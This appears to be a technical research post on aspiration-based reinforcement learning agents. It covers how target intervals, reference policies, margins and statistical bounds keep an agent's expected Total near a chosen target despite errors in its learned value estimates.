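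We can infer little from a relative margin about how extreme the agent's behaviour is. As *aspiration based q learning* warns, we know only that an agent with λ below 1 does not maximize, and it may come close enough to maximizing to exploit the reward. Central targets do not ensure moderate actions either. Suppose an agent has a week to come home with 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. If it always picks the action that puts its target closest to the middle of that action's interval, it harvests six apples, the most it can, on each of the first two days.

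### Shrinking the acceptable interval

The user can also protect against misses on feasible targets by shrinking the acceptable interval. If the miss is at most B in either direction, an agent that aims at least B inside both ends of the original acceptable interval will have an expected Total within it. The formula for the miss gives one possible B. For example, if the inconsistency is at most 0.1 at each of four steps, B is 0.4.

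Suppose the user accepts anything from 3 to 5 apples, the critics estimate the feasible interval as [0, 6.5], ε is 0.5 and B is 0.4. Shrinking the feasible interval by ε at each end gives the certified interval, [0.5, 6], and shrinking the acceptable interval by B gives [3.4, 4.6]. The agent has to aim at a point in both, so it should aim within [3.4, 4.6]. The user doesn't have to subtract both margins from the acceptable interval, which would leave only [3.9, 4.1]. If the acceptable interval were [5, 7] instead, both margins would matter, and the agent should aim between 5.4 and 6.

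If B holds for every target in the estimated interval, the user does not need ε. An agent that aimed at V̂_hi would then get at least V̂_hi − B, so the true upper end must be at least V̂_hi − B, and B already covers the shortfall of an infeasible target. In practice, B may be known to hold only for targets away from the ends. The user then needs both margins, because the certified interval keeps the agent where B applies.

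The same B works if the agent carries an interval through the episode instead of a single target, because rescaling shifts each end of the interval by a weighted average of the two inconsistencies, just as it shifts a single target. The user can therefore give the agent the whole interval [3.4, 4.6], which leaves it some freedom.

Dima and colleagues describe a trade-off in how the agent uses this freedom. Shrinking the acceptable set early gives the agent more freedom in choosing its next action but leaves it fewer acceptable behaviours to choose from later. Their algorithm freely picks one candidate action, for example one that looks safe, then adds others to balance it and makes the first action as likely as it can.

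Suppose the acceptable interval is [3, 5], the free action's feasible interval is [6, 9] and the balancing action's is [0, 3]. If the agent keeps the width at two apples, the actions get the intervals [6, 8] and [1, 3], and the free action can have a probability of at most 0.4. If the agent shrinks the width to one apple, the actions get [6, 7] and [2, 3], and the maximum probability rises to 0.5. The mixture's interval is then [4, 5], which touches the upper end of the acceptable interval. This kind of shrinking does not protect against wrong estimates, because the agent uses up the leeway to make the free action as likely as possible, and any upward error can then carry the expected Total above 5. The user therefore has to subtract B before the agent starts.

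### What interior targets offer

Besides ensuring that the target is feasible, keeping it away from the ends of the range gives the designer more policies to choose from. To average six apples, the robot has to walk and buy two packs. To average 3.5, it can walk or take the bus, and it can mix either with other actions.

A related method also provides some evidence that targets near the ends are harder to hit. It uses policies that learn from recorded behaviour and take a desired return as an input. Pei and colleagues report that these policies are especially likely to miss targets near the boundary of the returns in the data, or where the data contain few examples. Scarce data could harm critics in the same way, but these policies do not rescale a target between two estimated ends.

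Interior targets do not remove the rescaling bias, as the bus with the wrong intervals showed. In the worst case, a central target is no safer than one at the end, because a weighted average of two errors can be as large as the errors themselves if they have the same sign and size. The middle helps if the two critics' errors are independent. If both have the same typical size σ and average to zero, the typical size of their weighted average is

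σ · √((1 − λ)² + λ²).

This is 0.71σ at λ = 0.5 and 0.91σ at λ = 0.1. Keeping λ between 0.1 and 0.9 therefore guarantees a reduction of only 9 percent. The actual reduction may be smaller, since critics that learn from the same data may well make similar mistakes.

### Correcting the aim

If somebody has measured the miss, the user can compensate by asking for a different number. On the bus with the estimated interval [2, 5], an aim of E produces an average of

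2 + 2/3 · (E − 2)

apples. To get 3.5, the user should ask for 4.25. This aim lies three quarters of the way up the estimated interval, so the robot reaches the market with a target of 5.25 when the bus is on time, and 2/3 · 5.25 = 3.5.

The bus can deliver at most 4 apples on average, so it cannot reach the corrected aim. This does no harm, because the user no longer expects to get the amount set as the aim. The user should check that the bus can deliver the desired 3.5 apples on average and that the agent can process the aim, but the aim need not be achievable. A rule that kept every aim within the range of averages the bus can actually deliver would forbid the right correction.

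A user who doesn't know the formula might add the measured shortfall to the aim. Aiming at 3.5 yields 3.0, so the next aim is 4, which yields 3.33, and the one after that is 4.17, which yields 3.44. Each round removes two thirds of the remaining error. But if the critic underestimates the upper end and gives the bus the interval [2, 3], the same procedure never settles. A user who wants 2.5 apples aims at 2.5 and gets 3, lowers the aim to 2 and gets 2, then raises it to 2.5 again, never trying the correct aim of 2.25. With an even narrower interval, the corrections would grow until the aim reached the ends of the interval. Measuring the results of two different aims and drawing a line through them is safer, as long as the agent chooses the same actions for both.

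That condition can fail abruptly. When the robot estimates the bus at [2, 5], it takes the bus for any aim up to 5 and gets at most 4 apples. For any higher aim it walks, and since its estimates for walking are correct, it gets the number it aims for. No single aim therefore yields 4.5 apples, although walking could. To get 4.5 on average, the user would have to choose randomly between two aims.

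If the agent already aims at the top of its estimated interval, it acts as a maximizer with faulty estimates, and the user can't correct for errors by raising the target further. If the critics keep learning, their errors change, and the old correction may introduce new error.

### The targets a margin gives up

The certified interval loses the targets at its ends, which matters most when the user wants a Total close to the maximum. Success probabilities are an important case. Dima and colleagues show how to express such a probability as an expected Total, by giving the agent 1 if the desired event happens and 0 otherwise. A user who wants a probability of at least α can then set the acceptable interval to [α, 1].

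Suppose the best attainable probability is 0.98 and ε is 0.05. The critic's estimate of the upper end may be as low as 0.93, and subtracting the margin leaves 0.88, the highest probability the user can be sure of certifying. The agent could fail only 2 percent of the time, but the user may be unable to certify any target with a failure rate below 12 percent. Even if the estimate is 1, the maximum, the certified interval ends at 0.95. To be sure of certifying 0.97, the user would need an ε of 0.005, a tenth of the original error.

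The acceptable interval [α, 1] needs a margin only at its lower end, because no probability can exceed 1. This margin adds to the other loss. If the agent may miss its target by B, it has to aim for at least α + B, so the user can be sure of a guarantee only if α is at most 0.88 − B.

The same thing happens at the low end of the probability range, with events the agent should avoid. If the lowest attainable accident probability is 0.01 and ε is 0.05, the user may be unable to certify any target below 0.11.

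A margin rules out the highest targets, and how much that matters depends on what the quantity measures. If it is a doubtful proxy, the user loses little, because they had little reason to want those targets. But if the event is exactly what the user cares about and failure is serious, a certificate for 0.88 is a poor substitute for 0.98.

In that case the user may do better to maximize and give up the certificate for a chosen target. For a single decision with errors of at most 0.05, the bound from *Agents' Last Doubt* also gives the maximizer a success probability of at least 0.88. That is its worst case, and it reaches 0.98 if its estimates rank the best action first. An agent that aims at 0.88 and hits its target fails 12 percent of the time by design.

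## Narrower intervals made from policies the agent can carry out

A designer can choose two policies and use their expected Totals as the ends of a narrower interval, instead of moving each end of the feasible interval inward by some amount. Suppose the robot's cautious policy is to take the bus and buy one pack, and its ambitious policy is to walk and then toss a fair coin between one pack and two. These average 2 and 4.5 apples. The robot can attain every target in [2, 4.5] by choosing at random between the two policies with suitable probabilities. It can no longer aim at 5 apples, although some other policy would deliver them.

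Dima and colleagues call such policies reference policies. For a single quantity, they use the policies that minimize and maximize it, which gives the full feasible interval, but their proof also works for less extreme policies. The derivations below are our own unless we name a source.

### What the proof needs from the two ends

The original proof uses two properties of the endpoints, and neither requires them to be extreme. The first is consistency from one step to the next: an action's endpoint must equal the average gain plus the average endpoint of the next state. The values of any fixed policy π satisfy this, because

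Q^π(s, a) = Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · [δ(s, a, s′) + V^π(s′)].

The second property is that every state has an over-achieving and an under-achieving action. The ambitious policy's value in a state is an average over the actions it might take there, so at least one of these actions has a value at least as high as that average. The upper end of this action's interval is at least as high as the state's, so clipping cannot push the action's target below E(s). The same argument with the cautious policy shows that there is an under-achieving action.

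In the example, the market now has the interval [3, 4.5] and the bus has two thirds of that, [2, 3]. A target of 2.5 lies halfway up the bus's interval. If the bus arrives in time, the robot enters the market with a target of 3.75, halfway up [3, 4.5]. Otherwise the target is 0. The average of these targets is 2.5, which equals the bus's target. Subtracting a fixed margin from every interval breaks the first property as soon as the margin has to change, but the relative margin of the previous section preserves it. The ends of the intervals that the relative margin produces are the expected Totals of an agent that tosses one weighted coin and then either maximizes or minimizes.

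Dumas's proof, which also allows milder bounds, states one condition more strictly than necessary. It requires the value of every action in every state to lie between the two bounds, so staying at home, which is worth 0 apples, violates the condition when the lower bound is 2. The algebra only requires the bounds to enclose the value of what the agent will actually do next, and clipping and rescaling ensure that they do.

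The cautious policy may be worth more than the other policy in some states. λ then interpolates from the higher value to the lower, and the averages are still correct. If both policies have the same value after an action but different values in the next states, λ is undefined. Any value of λ then works as long as the agent uses the same one for every next state. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* uses 1/2.

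With learned critics, the formula for the miss stays the same, except that the inconsistencies are now those of the critics for the two reference policies. Narrowing the interval therefore doesn't reduce the miss by itself. It does make the critics' task easier, because they only evaluate two given policies instead of finding the best and worst behaviour, and anyone can check the result by running the policies. Dima and colleagues suggest expected SARSA for this evaluation, a learning method that averages the next state's action values over the choices a policy would make there.

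Milder endpoints also give the agent more freedom at the ends of its interval. With extreme endpoints, an agent at λ = 1 has to maximize the expected Total from then on. With milder ones, it only has to match the ambitious policy's expected Total. It can usually do this in several ways, some of which may include actions that neither reference policy would take. For example, with the interval [2, 4.5] and a target of 2.5, the robot can still mix walking with staying at home, in which case it stays at home with probability 1/6. Vetting the two policies therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave acceptably, and the critics have to be accurate in states that neither policy visits.

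### Bounds from fixed local positions

One way to get two moderate policies is to use Dumas's variant from the previous section, which keeps to a fixed relative position between the lowest and highest action values in every state, λ− for one policy and λ+ for the other. If no action has exactly the value at that position, the policy mixes the nearest action above it with the nearest one below. Dumas calls the values of these two policies safety bounds.

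These values can be learned with a small change to Q-learning, in which the update uses the value at position λ among the next state's actions instead of the highest one. According to Dumas, another intern proved that the estimates converge for every fixed λ. The two critics can learn independently, whereas the three estimators in his earlier algorithm depended on one another during training. The user can also change the target later without retraining the critics. If the lower bound is at most the upper bound in all the next states, the update preserves this order in the current state, so the bounds never change places. Dumas had little time to explore the method, and a later section covers his tests.

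The disadvantage is that the local positions compound. In the example with the return 20λ², the agent reaches the second decision with probability λ and can then expect 20λ. To keep an upper bound of 18, the designer would need λ+ = 0.95 instead of 0.9, or 0.99 if there were ten such decisions in a row.

Compounding can also work in the other direction. Suppose either of two decisions is enough to secure the 20. The agent gets nothing only if it misses both chances, so the policy at position λ is worth 20 · [1 − (1 − λ)²], which is 19.8 for λ+ = 0.9. The table gives the bounds for positions 0.1 and 0.9 as percentages of the maximum.

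| Task | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One apple or none on each of 100 days | 10% | 90% |
| Two decisions, both must succeed | 1% | 81% |
| Ten decisions, all must succeed | 0% | 35% |
| Two decisions, one success is enough | 19% | 99% |
| Ten decisions, one success is enough | 65% | 100% |

The first row shows no compounding because buying an apple today doesn't change what the shopper can do tomorrow. Dumas notes that the expected return is linear in λ whenever actions affect only the rewards. In the last row, the upper policy was meant to be moderate but is practically a maximizer, and targets below 65 percent can't be met. A designer should therefore judge the two policies by their expected Totals over the whole episode and adjust λ− and λ+ until those Totals are acceptable.

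### One coin toss at the start

The most error-tolerant way to use two reference policies is to choose between them once, before the episode starts, and then to follow the chosen one to the end. Let v̂_lo and v̂_hi be their estimated expected Totals, and let e_lo and e_hi be the errors of these estimates. The agent picks the upper policy with probability

p = (E − v̂_lo) / (v̂_hi − v̂_lo),

and the miss is

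miss = −[(1 − p) · e_lo + p · e_hi].

For any target between the two estimates, the expected return misses the target by at most the larger of the two errors, however long the episode lasts. The 100-day shopper rescaled its target every day and ended 8.3 apples above its target, although no estimate was off by more than 0.1. With a single toss and errors of the same size, its expected return would miss by at most 0.1 apples.

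The toss is so tolerant because it uses only two numbers, which the user can estimate by running each policy many times and averaging the Totals. It needs no model of the world and no critics for later states. A longer episode may make the Totals more variable and so require more runs for the same accuracy, but errors do not build up from step to step.

A designer can also combine the two methods by letting the agent rescale for the first k steps and then choose randomly between the reference policies from the state it has reached. If no inconsistency exceeds κ and no estimated state value is off by more than ε, the expected return misses the target by at most κk + ε. Each additional step of rescaling gives the agent more freedom to choose its actions but raises this bound by κ.

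### How far milder policies answer the safety objection

*Aspiration-based designs 2* rejects a coin toss between the maximizer and the minimizer as "catastrophic for safety", because of cases like the ice age and the runaway greenhouse effect. It also considers tossing a coin at every step between the two most extreme actions. Some fixed probability would give the right average, because the expected Total varies continuously with it. But according to the post, that probability seems impractical to compute, and the agent would still take an extreme action at every step.

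Much of the objection to the single toss concerns the distance between the two outcomes. The variance of the Total is the average variance within the two policies plus

p · (1 − p) · (v_hi − v_lo)²,

so bringing the policies closer together shrinks the part that the toss adds. Suppose the shopper wants 50 apples in 100 days. A toss between never buying and always buying ends with 0 or 100 apples, a standard deviation of 50. If the two policies instead buy on 40 and on 60 fixed days, the standard deviation is 10. The user pays for this with targets, since the shopper can now aim only at values between 40 and 60.

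Using more than two policies avoids most of that loss. With eleven policies that buy 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 apples, the shopper can choose at random between the policies on either side of any target. For a target of 47, it buys 50 apples with probability 0.7 and 40 otherwise. The standard deviation never exceeds 5, and the expected number of apples still misses the target by at most the larger of the two policies' evaluation errors. The shopper needs the maximizer only for targets above 90. This method requires evaluating all eleven policies, but only once.

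Closer outcomes don't make the policies themselves safe. A climate policy with an expected warming of 0.3 degrees might risk either an ice age or extreme warming, or reach that average by destructive means. The user has to inspect what each policy does, which is easier with a short list of fixed policies than with an agent that constructs new behaviour for every target. The list could include what Dima and colleagues call a default policy, which an agent might learn by watching people do similar tasks. They use it only to measure how far the agent's choices depart from normal behaviour.

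The designer also gives up the chance to steer the agent along the way. Dima and colleagues want the agent to use its freedom at each step to avoid, for example, states from which it could make the world's future very unpredictable. With a single toss, the designer has to build such precautions into the reference policies beforehand.

Finally, the agent stops aiming at the target once it has randomly chosen a policy. Suppose a user wants no warming on average and the two policies produce −0.2 and 0.3 degrees. The agent picks the cooler one with probability 0.6, which makes the average zero, but the planet gets only one of the two results. If the task happens only once, the user should agree to the random choice only if both policies would be acceptable on their own.

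Deviations from the target do less harm when a task is repeated. In *Aspiration-based designs 2*, the household eats 21 apples a week and wants 5 in reserve, so each week it sets the target to 21 + (5 − x), where x is the current stock. If the robot brings home m apples too many, the stock after shopping is 26 + m, and the next target is lower by m. The household corrects each week's deviation a week later, whether it came from the coin or from a wrong estimate. A constant bias shifts the stock but does not accumulate.

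### Several quantities at once

Suppose a pack of apples costs 3 euros and a bus ticket 1 euro, and the user cares about both apples and spending. Three policies give three points: staying at home (0 apples, 0 euros), walking and buying two packs (6, 6), and taking the bus and buying one pack (2, 3). The agent can attain every point in the triangle between them on average. For example, it gets an average of 3 apples for 3.50 euros by choosing one of the three policies at random, with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 respectively. If the estimates are wrong, the error in this average is the weighted average of the three policies' errors, so it is no larger than the largest of them.

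For d quantities, Dima and colleagues choose d + 1 reference policies. The expected Totals of these policies are the corners of a simplex, the d-dimensional counterpart of a triangle. Every state and every action has such a simplex. To carry a target from an action to the next state, the agent writes it as a weighted average of the corners of the action's simplex and applies the same weights to the corners of the next state's simplex. Like rescaling, this works because each corner is the value of one fixed policy and is therefore consistent from step to step. With one quantity, there are two corners with weights 1 − λ and λ, and the method reduces to rescaling between intervals.

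The choice of actions generalizes too. For each corner of the state's simplex, the agent selects a candidate action whose simplex intersects the line from the target to that corner. The action that the corner's policy would take always meets this condition. The agent then adds one freely chosen action and computes probabilities for all the selected actions so that their mixture matches the target.

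The values of the reference policies have to surround the target. A lemma by Dima and colleagues shows that suitable policies exist for every feasible target, even among policies that never randomize and need no memory. *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook*, a short sketch of the method for several quantities, uses policies that each maximize some weighted combination of the quantities, which reintroduces maximizers. Dima and colleagues instead search for policies whose values lie in suitable directions from the target, rating actions by direction, not distance. They have not proven a limit on how long the search takes. In simulations with 1,000 environments for each number of quantities d from one to eight, the search needed fewer than 2d + 1 policies on average, so fewer than 11 for five quantities.

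The construction also assumes that no simplex is degenerate (flat). Dima and colleagues expect this to hold almost surely if there are enough actions with enough possible consequences, but it often fails near the end of an episode. At the market, the robot can only buy one pack or two, so the values of all three policies lie on the line from (3, 3) to (6, 6), and the triangle collapses to a segment. The same happens at any last decision with fewer than d + 1 actions.

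With exact values, this does little harm. A point on the segment may have several sets of weights, but any of them gives the right average if the agent uses the same set for every next state. With learned values, a flat triangle may appear as a very thin one, and small errors can then change the weights drastically. Even so, because the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, the error at one step is no larger than the largest inconsistency at a corner.

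Dima and colleagues leave the simplices as they are and shrink only the acceptable set, the counterpart of the acceptable interval. As with one quantity, this serves the agent's freedom of action and does not protect against wrong estimates. With T steps left, one proposed schedule multiplies the set's diameter by

(1 − 1/T)^(1/d),

so its volume falls linearly and the set ends as a single point. In an episode of ten steps, a tenth of the original volume goes at each step.

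Shrinking the simplex itself, to keep targets away from its boundary, becomes expensive as the number of quantities grows. If the designer scales it by a factor r, only r^d of its volume remains. A factor of 0.9 leaves 59 percent in five dimensions. The loss is far greater if the designer copies the relative margin of the previous section and requires every reference policy to have a weight of at least η. This scales the simplex by 1 − (d + 1)η:

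| Number of quantities | Volume left after scaling by 0.9 | Volume left if every weight is at least 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | 81% | 49% |
| 5 | 59% | 1% |
| 9 | 39% | a single point |

Even before any shrinking, a single simplex may cover little of the feasible set. If an agent can control five quantities independently, the feasible set is a five-dimensional box, and no simplex inside it fills more than 1/24 of its volume.

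Volume is a crude measure of the loss, because a user usually has one target in mind and can choose policies that surround it. That works for targets in the interior of the feasible set, but a user who wants each of five events to happen with close to its maximum probability is asking for a corner of the box, which no attainable policies can surround.

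## Measuring the error and setting the margin

Every margin so far depends on a number ε that somebody has to supply. If ε is too small, the certificate is false, and if it is too large, the user gives up targets unnecessarily. The calculations in this section are our own unless we name a source.

### Which way the estimates err

Suppose the market has four stalls and the robot can buy exactly three apples at any one of them. The market's feasible interval is then [3, 3]. The upper critic estimates each stall's value with an independent error drawn uniformly from between −c and c. The estimated upper end of the market's interval is the highest of the four estimates, so it usually comes from a stall with a positive error.

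The highest of m independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 is m/(m + 1) on average. Stretching the range from [0, 1] to [−c, c] turns this into

2c · m/(m + 1) − c = c · (m − 1)/(m + 1),

which is 0.6c for four stalls. The lower end is the lowest of four estimates, so it comes out 0.6c too low. With errors of up to one apple, the market's interval appears to be [2.4, 3.6] on average, although no policy can get anything but 3.

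The formula comes from *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1993) and gives the largest average bias that errors of this kind can cause in one update. The bias disappears if the best action is so far ahead of the second-best that their error ranges do not overlap. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected a large bias in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, and a small one in games with few good moves.

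The highest estimate can be too high even when the errors are not independent or evenly spread. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, considered m equally good actions whose errors add up to zero and have a mean square of C. The highest estimate is then at least √(C/(m − 1)) too high, whatever caused the errors. Neural networks add another bias. According to *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), a reward that raises the estimate for one state also raises it for a similar next state, and the next update then uses that raised estimate in its target.

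Q-learning passes the bias backwards, because the upper end of each state's interval enters the estimates for the states before it. If every state offers four equally good actions, each step adds another 0.6c. With a discount factor γ, the sum approaches 0.6γc/(1 − γ), or 59c for γ = 0.99. Van Hasselt found a large bias in a roulette experiment in *Double Q-learning* (2010). The player could walk away or choose from 170 bets, nearly all with an expected loss of about five cents per dollar, so the best attainable expected return was zero. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning with a common learning-rate schedule valued every bet at more than 20 dollars. A user who trusted these values as the upper end of the interval could set a target of 10 dollars, which no policy attains.

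A biased end makes infeasible targets look feasible, but it need not make the agent miss feasible ones. Once learning has settled, each action's estimate differs from its one-step average only by that action's own noise. The inconsistency therefore includes the chosen action's noise but not the bias from later steps. An agent with a target at the top has to take the action with the highest estimate, so it falls 0.6c short on average at each step where the actions are equally good. With a central target, the agent can choose among actions on other grounds, and the errors of its choices average out to roughly zero over many training runs. This is a stronger argument for interior targets than the hope that two critics' errors will offset each other, although any particular critic can still be wrong about the actions the agent favours.

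Training that stops too early causes a different error. Learned values usually start near zero, and each update moves them only part of the way. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the influence of the starting values fades geometrically. At a learning rate of 0.1, 12 percent of the initial error remains after 20 updates towards a fixed number. In practice the number isn't fixed, because a reward ten steps away has to pass back through ten sets of estimates. *aspiration based q learning* reports that in its tests, if gains are positive, both ends of the interval stay too low during this time. This error works against the bias from the maximum at the upper end, while the two errors add up at the lower end. A user who knows only the learning method therefore can't tell whether the upper end is too high or too low, and has to allow for both.

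### Corrections during training

Van Hasselt's double Q-learning counters the upward bias of maximization by splitting the data between two estimators. One selects the best-looking action and the other supplies its value, so a lucky error in the first no longer inflates the result. He proved that the underlying estimator is never too high on average, but that it is too low on average whenever the first estimator may select an inferior action. Van Hasselt and colleagues later adapted the idea to deep networks. They compared estimated values in Atari games with the returns that the trained agents collected, and found that the standard network sometimes overestimated them enormously, even though the games were deterministic. Their variant came much closer, but it is only a partial remedy according to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025). Slides for *ADDQ*, a 2025 method that adjusts the correction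 to the local variance, show a small example in which Q-learning overestimates and double Q-learning underestimates.

Another remedy is to train two critics and use the lower of their values in every update. *Suppressing Overestimation in Q-Learning through Adversarial Behaviors* (2023) attributes this clipped estimator to Fujimoto and colleagues (2018). *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) takes the minimum over a larger number of estimates. For the lower end of the interval, a designer would have to take the highest estimate instead.

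For an agent with a target, this amounts to a hidden margin at every step. *RE-SAC* (2026) expresses the deduction as the difference between the critics' mean and their minimum, which for two critics is half the distance between them. If two upper critics differ by 0.2 apples, each update lowers the upper end by 0.1. If the lower critics raise the lower end by the same amount, and nothing else offsets these changes, the effect is the same as that of the cut action intervals in an earlier section, where a margin of 0.1 and a λ of 0.75 added up to a miss of one apple over twenty steps. The deduction also depends on the number of critics. *UNIQ* (2026) gives a formula for critics with independent, normally distributed errors, which puts the minimum 0.56 standard deviations below the mean for two critics and 1.54 for ten. Nothing ensures that the deduction cancels the bias from taking the maximum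 over actions.

Another method sounds closer to aspiration-based agents. Çiftçi (2025), in *Sat-EnQ*, borrows the idea of satisficing to stop values from growing too quickly early in training. The update moves each estimate towards

r + γ · min{ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′), B(s′) + h },

where r is the immediate reward, B(s′) is a running average of the returns that the agent has obtained from state s′, and h is a fixed allowance, set to 0.5. An estimate can therefore exceed past experience only by a limited amount. Four small networks learn in this way, each from its own data. A larger network then learns to reproduce their average and continues training with the double estimator of van Hasselt and colleagues, without the cap.

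Çiftçi reports that in CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, the method averaged a return of 354 over ten training runs, compared with 249 for an ordinary deep Q-network. The variance between runs fell by a factor of 3.8. Half of the ordinary networks, but none of the new ones, ended below 50 percent of the optimal return. In a slippery grid world, the success rate rose from 5 to 85 percent. In Acrobot, where rewards are rare, the method always got the minimum return of −500, while the ordinary network averaged −80. Çiftçi attributes this to the conservative updates, which discourage the exploration needed to find a rare reward.

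These results concern stable maximization. Çiftçi never compares the estimated values with the true ones, so the experiments provide no value for ε. The write-up also contains errors. The formula for an additional penalty penalizes estimates below the cap, although the text describes it as a way to limit high estimates. The stated upper bound on the updated values omits the immediate reward.

The cap could still be useful for an upper critic. Suppose the designer keeps it permanently and also sets each state's upper end to its highest action value or the cap, whichever is smaller. With exact values, the two properties that the proof needs from reference policies then hold. This gives a milder upper end, as long as the cap stays above the lower end. Nobody seems to have tried this.

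### Bounds from trial runs

As with the single coin toss, the user can estimate the values of the two reference policies from trial runs. To certify that a target is feasible, the user needs only a lower bound L on the upper policy's value and an upper bound U on the lower policy's value. Every target from U to L then lies between two values that the agent can attain. If the upper policy is worth more than L, this range leaves out some feasible targets but still contains no infeasible ones.

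Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, provides such bounds for independent runs. If all Totals lie between 0 and 1, the probability that the average of n runs exceeds the true value by t or more is at most

exp(−2nt²),

and the same holds for falling short. Setting this to 2.5 percent and solving for t gives

t = √(ln 40 / 2n).

The user subtracts t from the upper policy's average and adds it to the lower policy's. The probability that both bounds hold is then at least 95 percent. This narrows the range by 0.136 at each end with 100 runs and by 0.043 with 1,000.

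For other quantities, t grows in proportion to the range of possible Totals. The robot's cautious policy brings home 0 or 3 apples and its ambitious policy 3 or 6, so the range is 3 for each. If the averages happen to match the true values of 2 and 4.5, the user gets these intervals:

| Runs per policy | Cost per end, Totals in [0, 1] | Cost per end, in apples | Certified interval, in apples |
|---|---|---|---|
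| 100 | 0.136 | 0.41 | [2.41, 4.09] |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.13 | [2.13, 4.37] |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.04 | [2.04, 4.46] |

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable returns possible, so its bound is looser than necessary when a policy nearly always succeeds. For success probabilities, the user can calculate a bound from the binomial distribution instead. If a policy succeeds in 980 of 1,000 runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.937, while the binomial calculation gives about 0.969. An earlier example needed an error of 0.005 to certify a success probability of 0.97 when 0.98 was the best attainable. This requires about 74,000 runs with Hoeffding's inequality and roughly 4,000 with the binomial calculation.

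The bias of the maximum can return if the user tests several policies and keeps the one with the best average. The user can avoid it by re-estimating the chosen policy's average from fresh runs, which is the idea behind the double estimator. Alternatively, the user can divide the 2.5 percent risk among the candidates. With eleven policies and 1,000 runs of each, this raises the margin at each end from 0.043 to 0.055.

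More runs cannot remove all the error caused by wrong records. In *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, Maity and Mitra (2026) prove a bound on the error of an average of bounded samples, some of which an adversary has replaced. One part of the bound shrinks as the sample grows, but the other is proportional to the share of replaced samples and does not shrink. For example, if the Totals lie between 0 and 1 and 1 percent of them are wrong, their average can be off by 0.01 however many runs there are.

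Measuring the error this way also requires running the two policies. If they are the maximizer and the minimizer, running them in the real world means doing what the user wanted to avoid, so the user needs a simulator or milder policies.

### What the runs leave uncertified

The two bounds apply to the situation in which the runs began. They are enough to show that the target is feasible for an agent that tosses a coin once to choose between the two policies. To also bound how far that agent misses its target, the user needs upper and lower bounds on both estimates. If the total risk stays at 5 percent, this widens the error bound at 1,000 runs from 0.043 to 0.047. An agent that rescales at every step also relies on the intervals for all the later states and actions it may encounter, and the runs may provide little data on those.

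In a simulator, the user can also start runs from later states. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, did this to test agents that predict the whole distribution of their returns. He stored copies of simple video games in mid-play, forced an action and let the agent continue, usually 2,000 times for each state and action. He examined 2,450 states with 9.6 million runs, for less than nine dollars of computing time. His first attempt failed because copying a game also copied its random number generator, so every run from the same copy had the same outcome. The average of such runs would look perfectly precise but could be far off.

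With 2,000 runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives an allowance for sampling error of 0.030 for a single bound. The allowance rises to 0.054 for 4,900 bounds that must all hold with 95 percent probability, so checking many states at once is practical. Choosing the states is harder, because the agent may later enter states nobody has sampled, especially after actions it rarely takes.

Maity and Mitra also bound the largest error that Q-learning makes in a finite table of states and actions. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, but it depends on how often the data include the least-visited combination of state and action. It also contains an unspecified constant, so a user can't compute ε from it.

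It may be more practical to run the aspiration-based agent itself and compare its average Total with the target. These runs include later states and rare actions as often as the agent encounters them. For the robot with a target of 2.5 and possible Totals from 0 to 6 apples, 1,000 runs are enough to measure the miss to within 0.26 apples with 95 percent probability. This gives the user the bound B from an earlier section directly, but only for that target.

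These measurements can become outdated when the agent or its environment changes. If the critics continue to learn, the agent's policy changes, and the old runs no longer measure the current policy. For a change in the environment, suppose the market starts to run out of second packs on half of the days. The ambitious policy then averages 3.75 apples instead of 4.5, which is below the lower bound of 4.09 from 100 runs. More runs from before the change would have raised that bound, putting it further from the new average.

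### Other sources of ε

When running a policy is too risky or expensive, the user may have records of a different policy. Off-policy evaluation weights each recorded episode by the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) credits Thomas and colleagues (2015) with deriving lower confidence bounds from such weighted averages, the kind of bound an upper policy needs. The same method works for a lower policy if the user reverses the sign of the returns.

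Long episodes greatly increase the amount of data this requires. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability at each of ten steps, and the new policy always takes the first. On average, only one recorded episode in 1,024 matches the new policy, and its return is multiplied by 1,024. The range of the weighted returns grows by the same factor, so Hoeffding's inequality requires about a million times as many episodes for the same precision. Sharper inequalities require fewer episodes, but none can provide information about actions that the records don't contain.

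Newer methods are designed to get more out of the data, so it is necessary to check whether their intervals contain the true value as often as they should. *PERRY* (2025), which uses auxiliary data, reports this coverage over 50 repetitions for nominal 95 percent intervals. Fifty is a small number for this purpose, because a method with a true coverage of 90 percent would still have a one-in-four chance of covering the true value in at least 47 of the 50 repetitions (94 percent).

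Conformal prediction measures a model's errors on held-out data and makes its prediction intervals wide enough to cover most of them. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to episodes that never end. It completes each recorded stretch of rewards with a random draw from a learned distribution of the remaining return. The coverage guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and errors in the learned distribution or the estimated weights weaken it.

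Even with perfect coverage, these intervals would not provide ε, because they are meant to contain the return of one new episode, not the expected return. The ambitious policy brings 3 or 6 apples with equal probability, so a 95 percent interval must include both numbers, however much data there is. An interval can also be too narrow to contain the expected return. If a policy returns 1 in 96 percent of episodes and 0 in the rest, an interval containing only the value 1 covers more than 95 percent of episodes, but the expected return is 0.96. A user who took 1 as the upper end would accept targets above 0.96, which this policy can't deliver in expectation.

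An easier method is to train several critics and use their disagreement as ε, but this misses any error they share. In *CARE-VI*, Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own pair of critics and add a fixed minimum of 0.05 to the estimated uncertainty, which they check on separate data. The minimum passed all their checks, including some with shared noise, but the checks used artificial noise of known size. In real training, a shared bias is likely. A dozen critics trained by ordinary Q-learning on the roulette table could all value the bets at about 20 dollars, with little disagreement.

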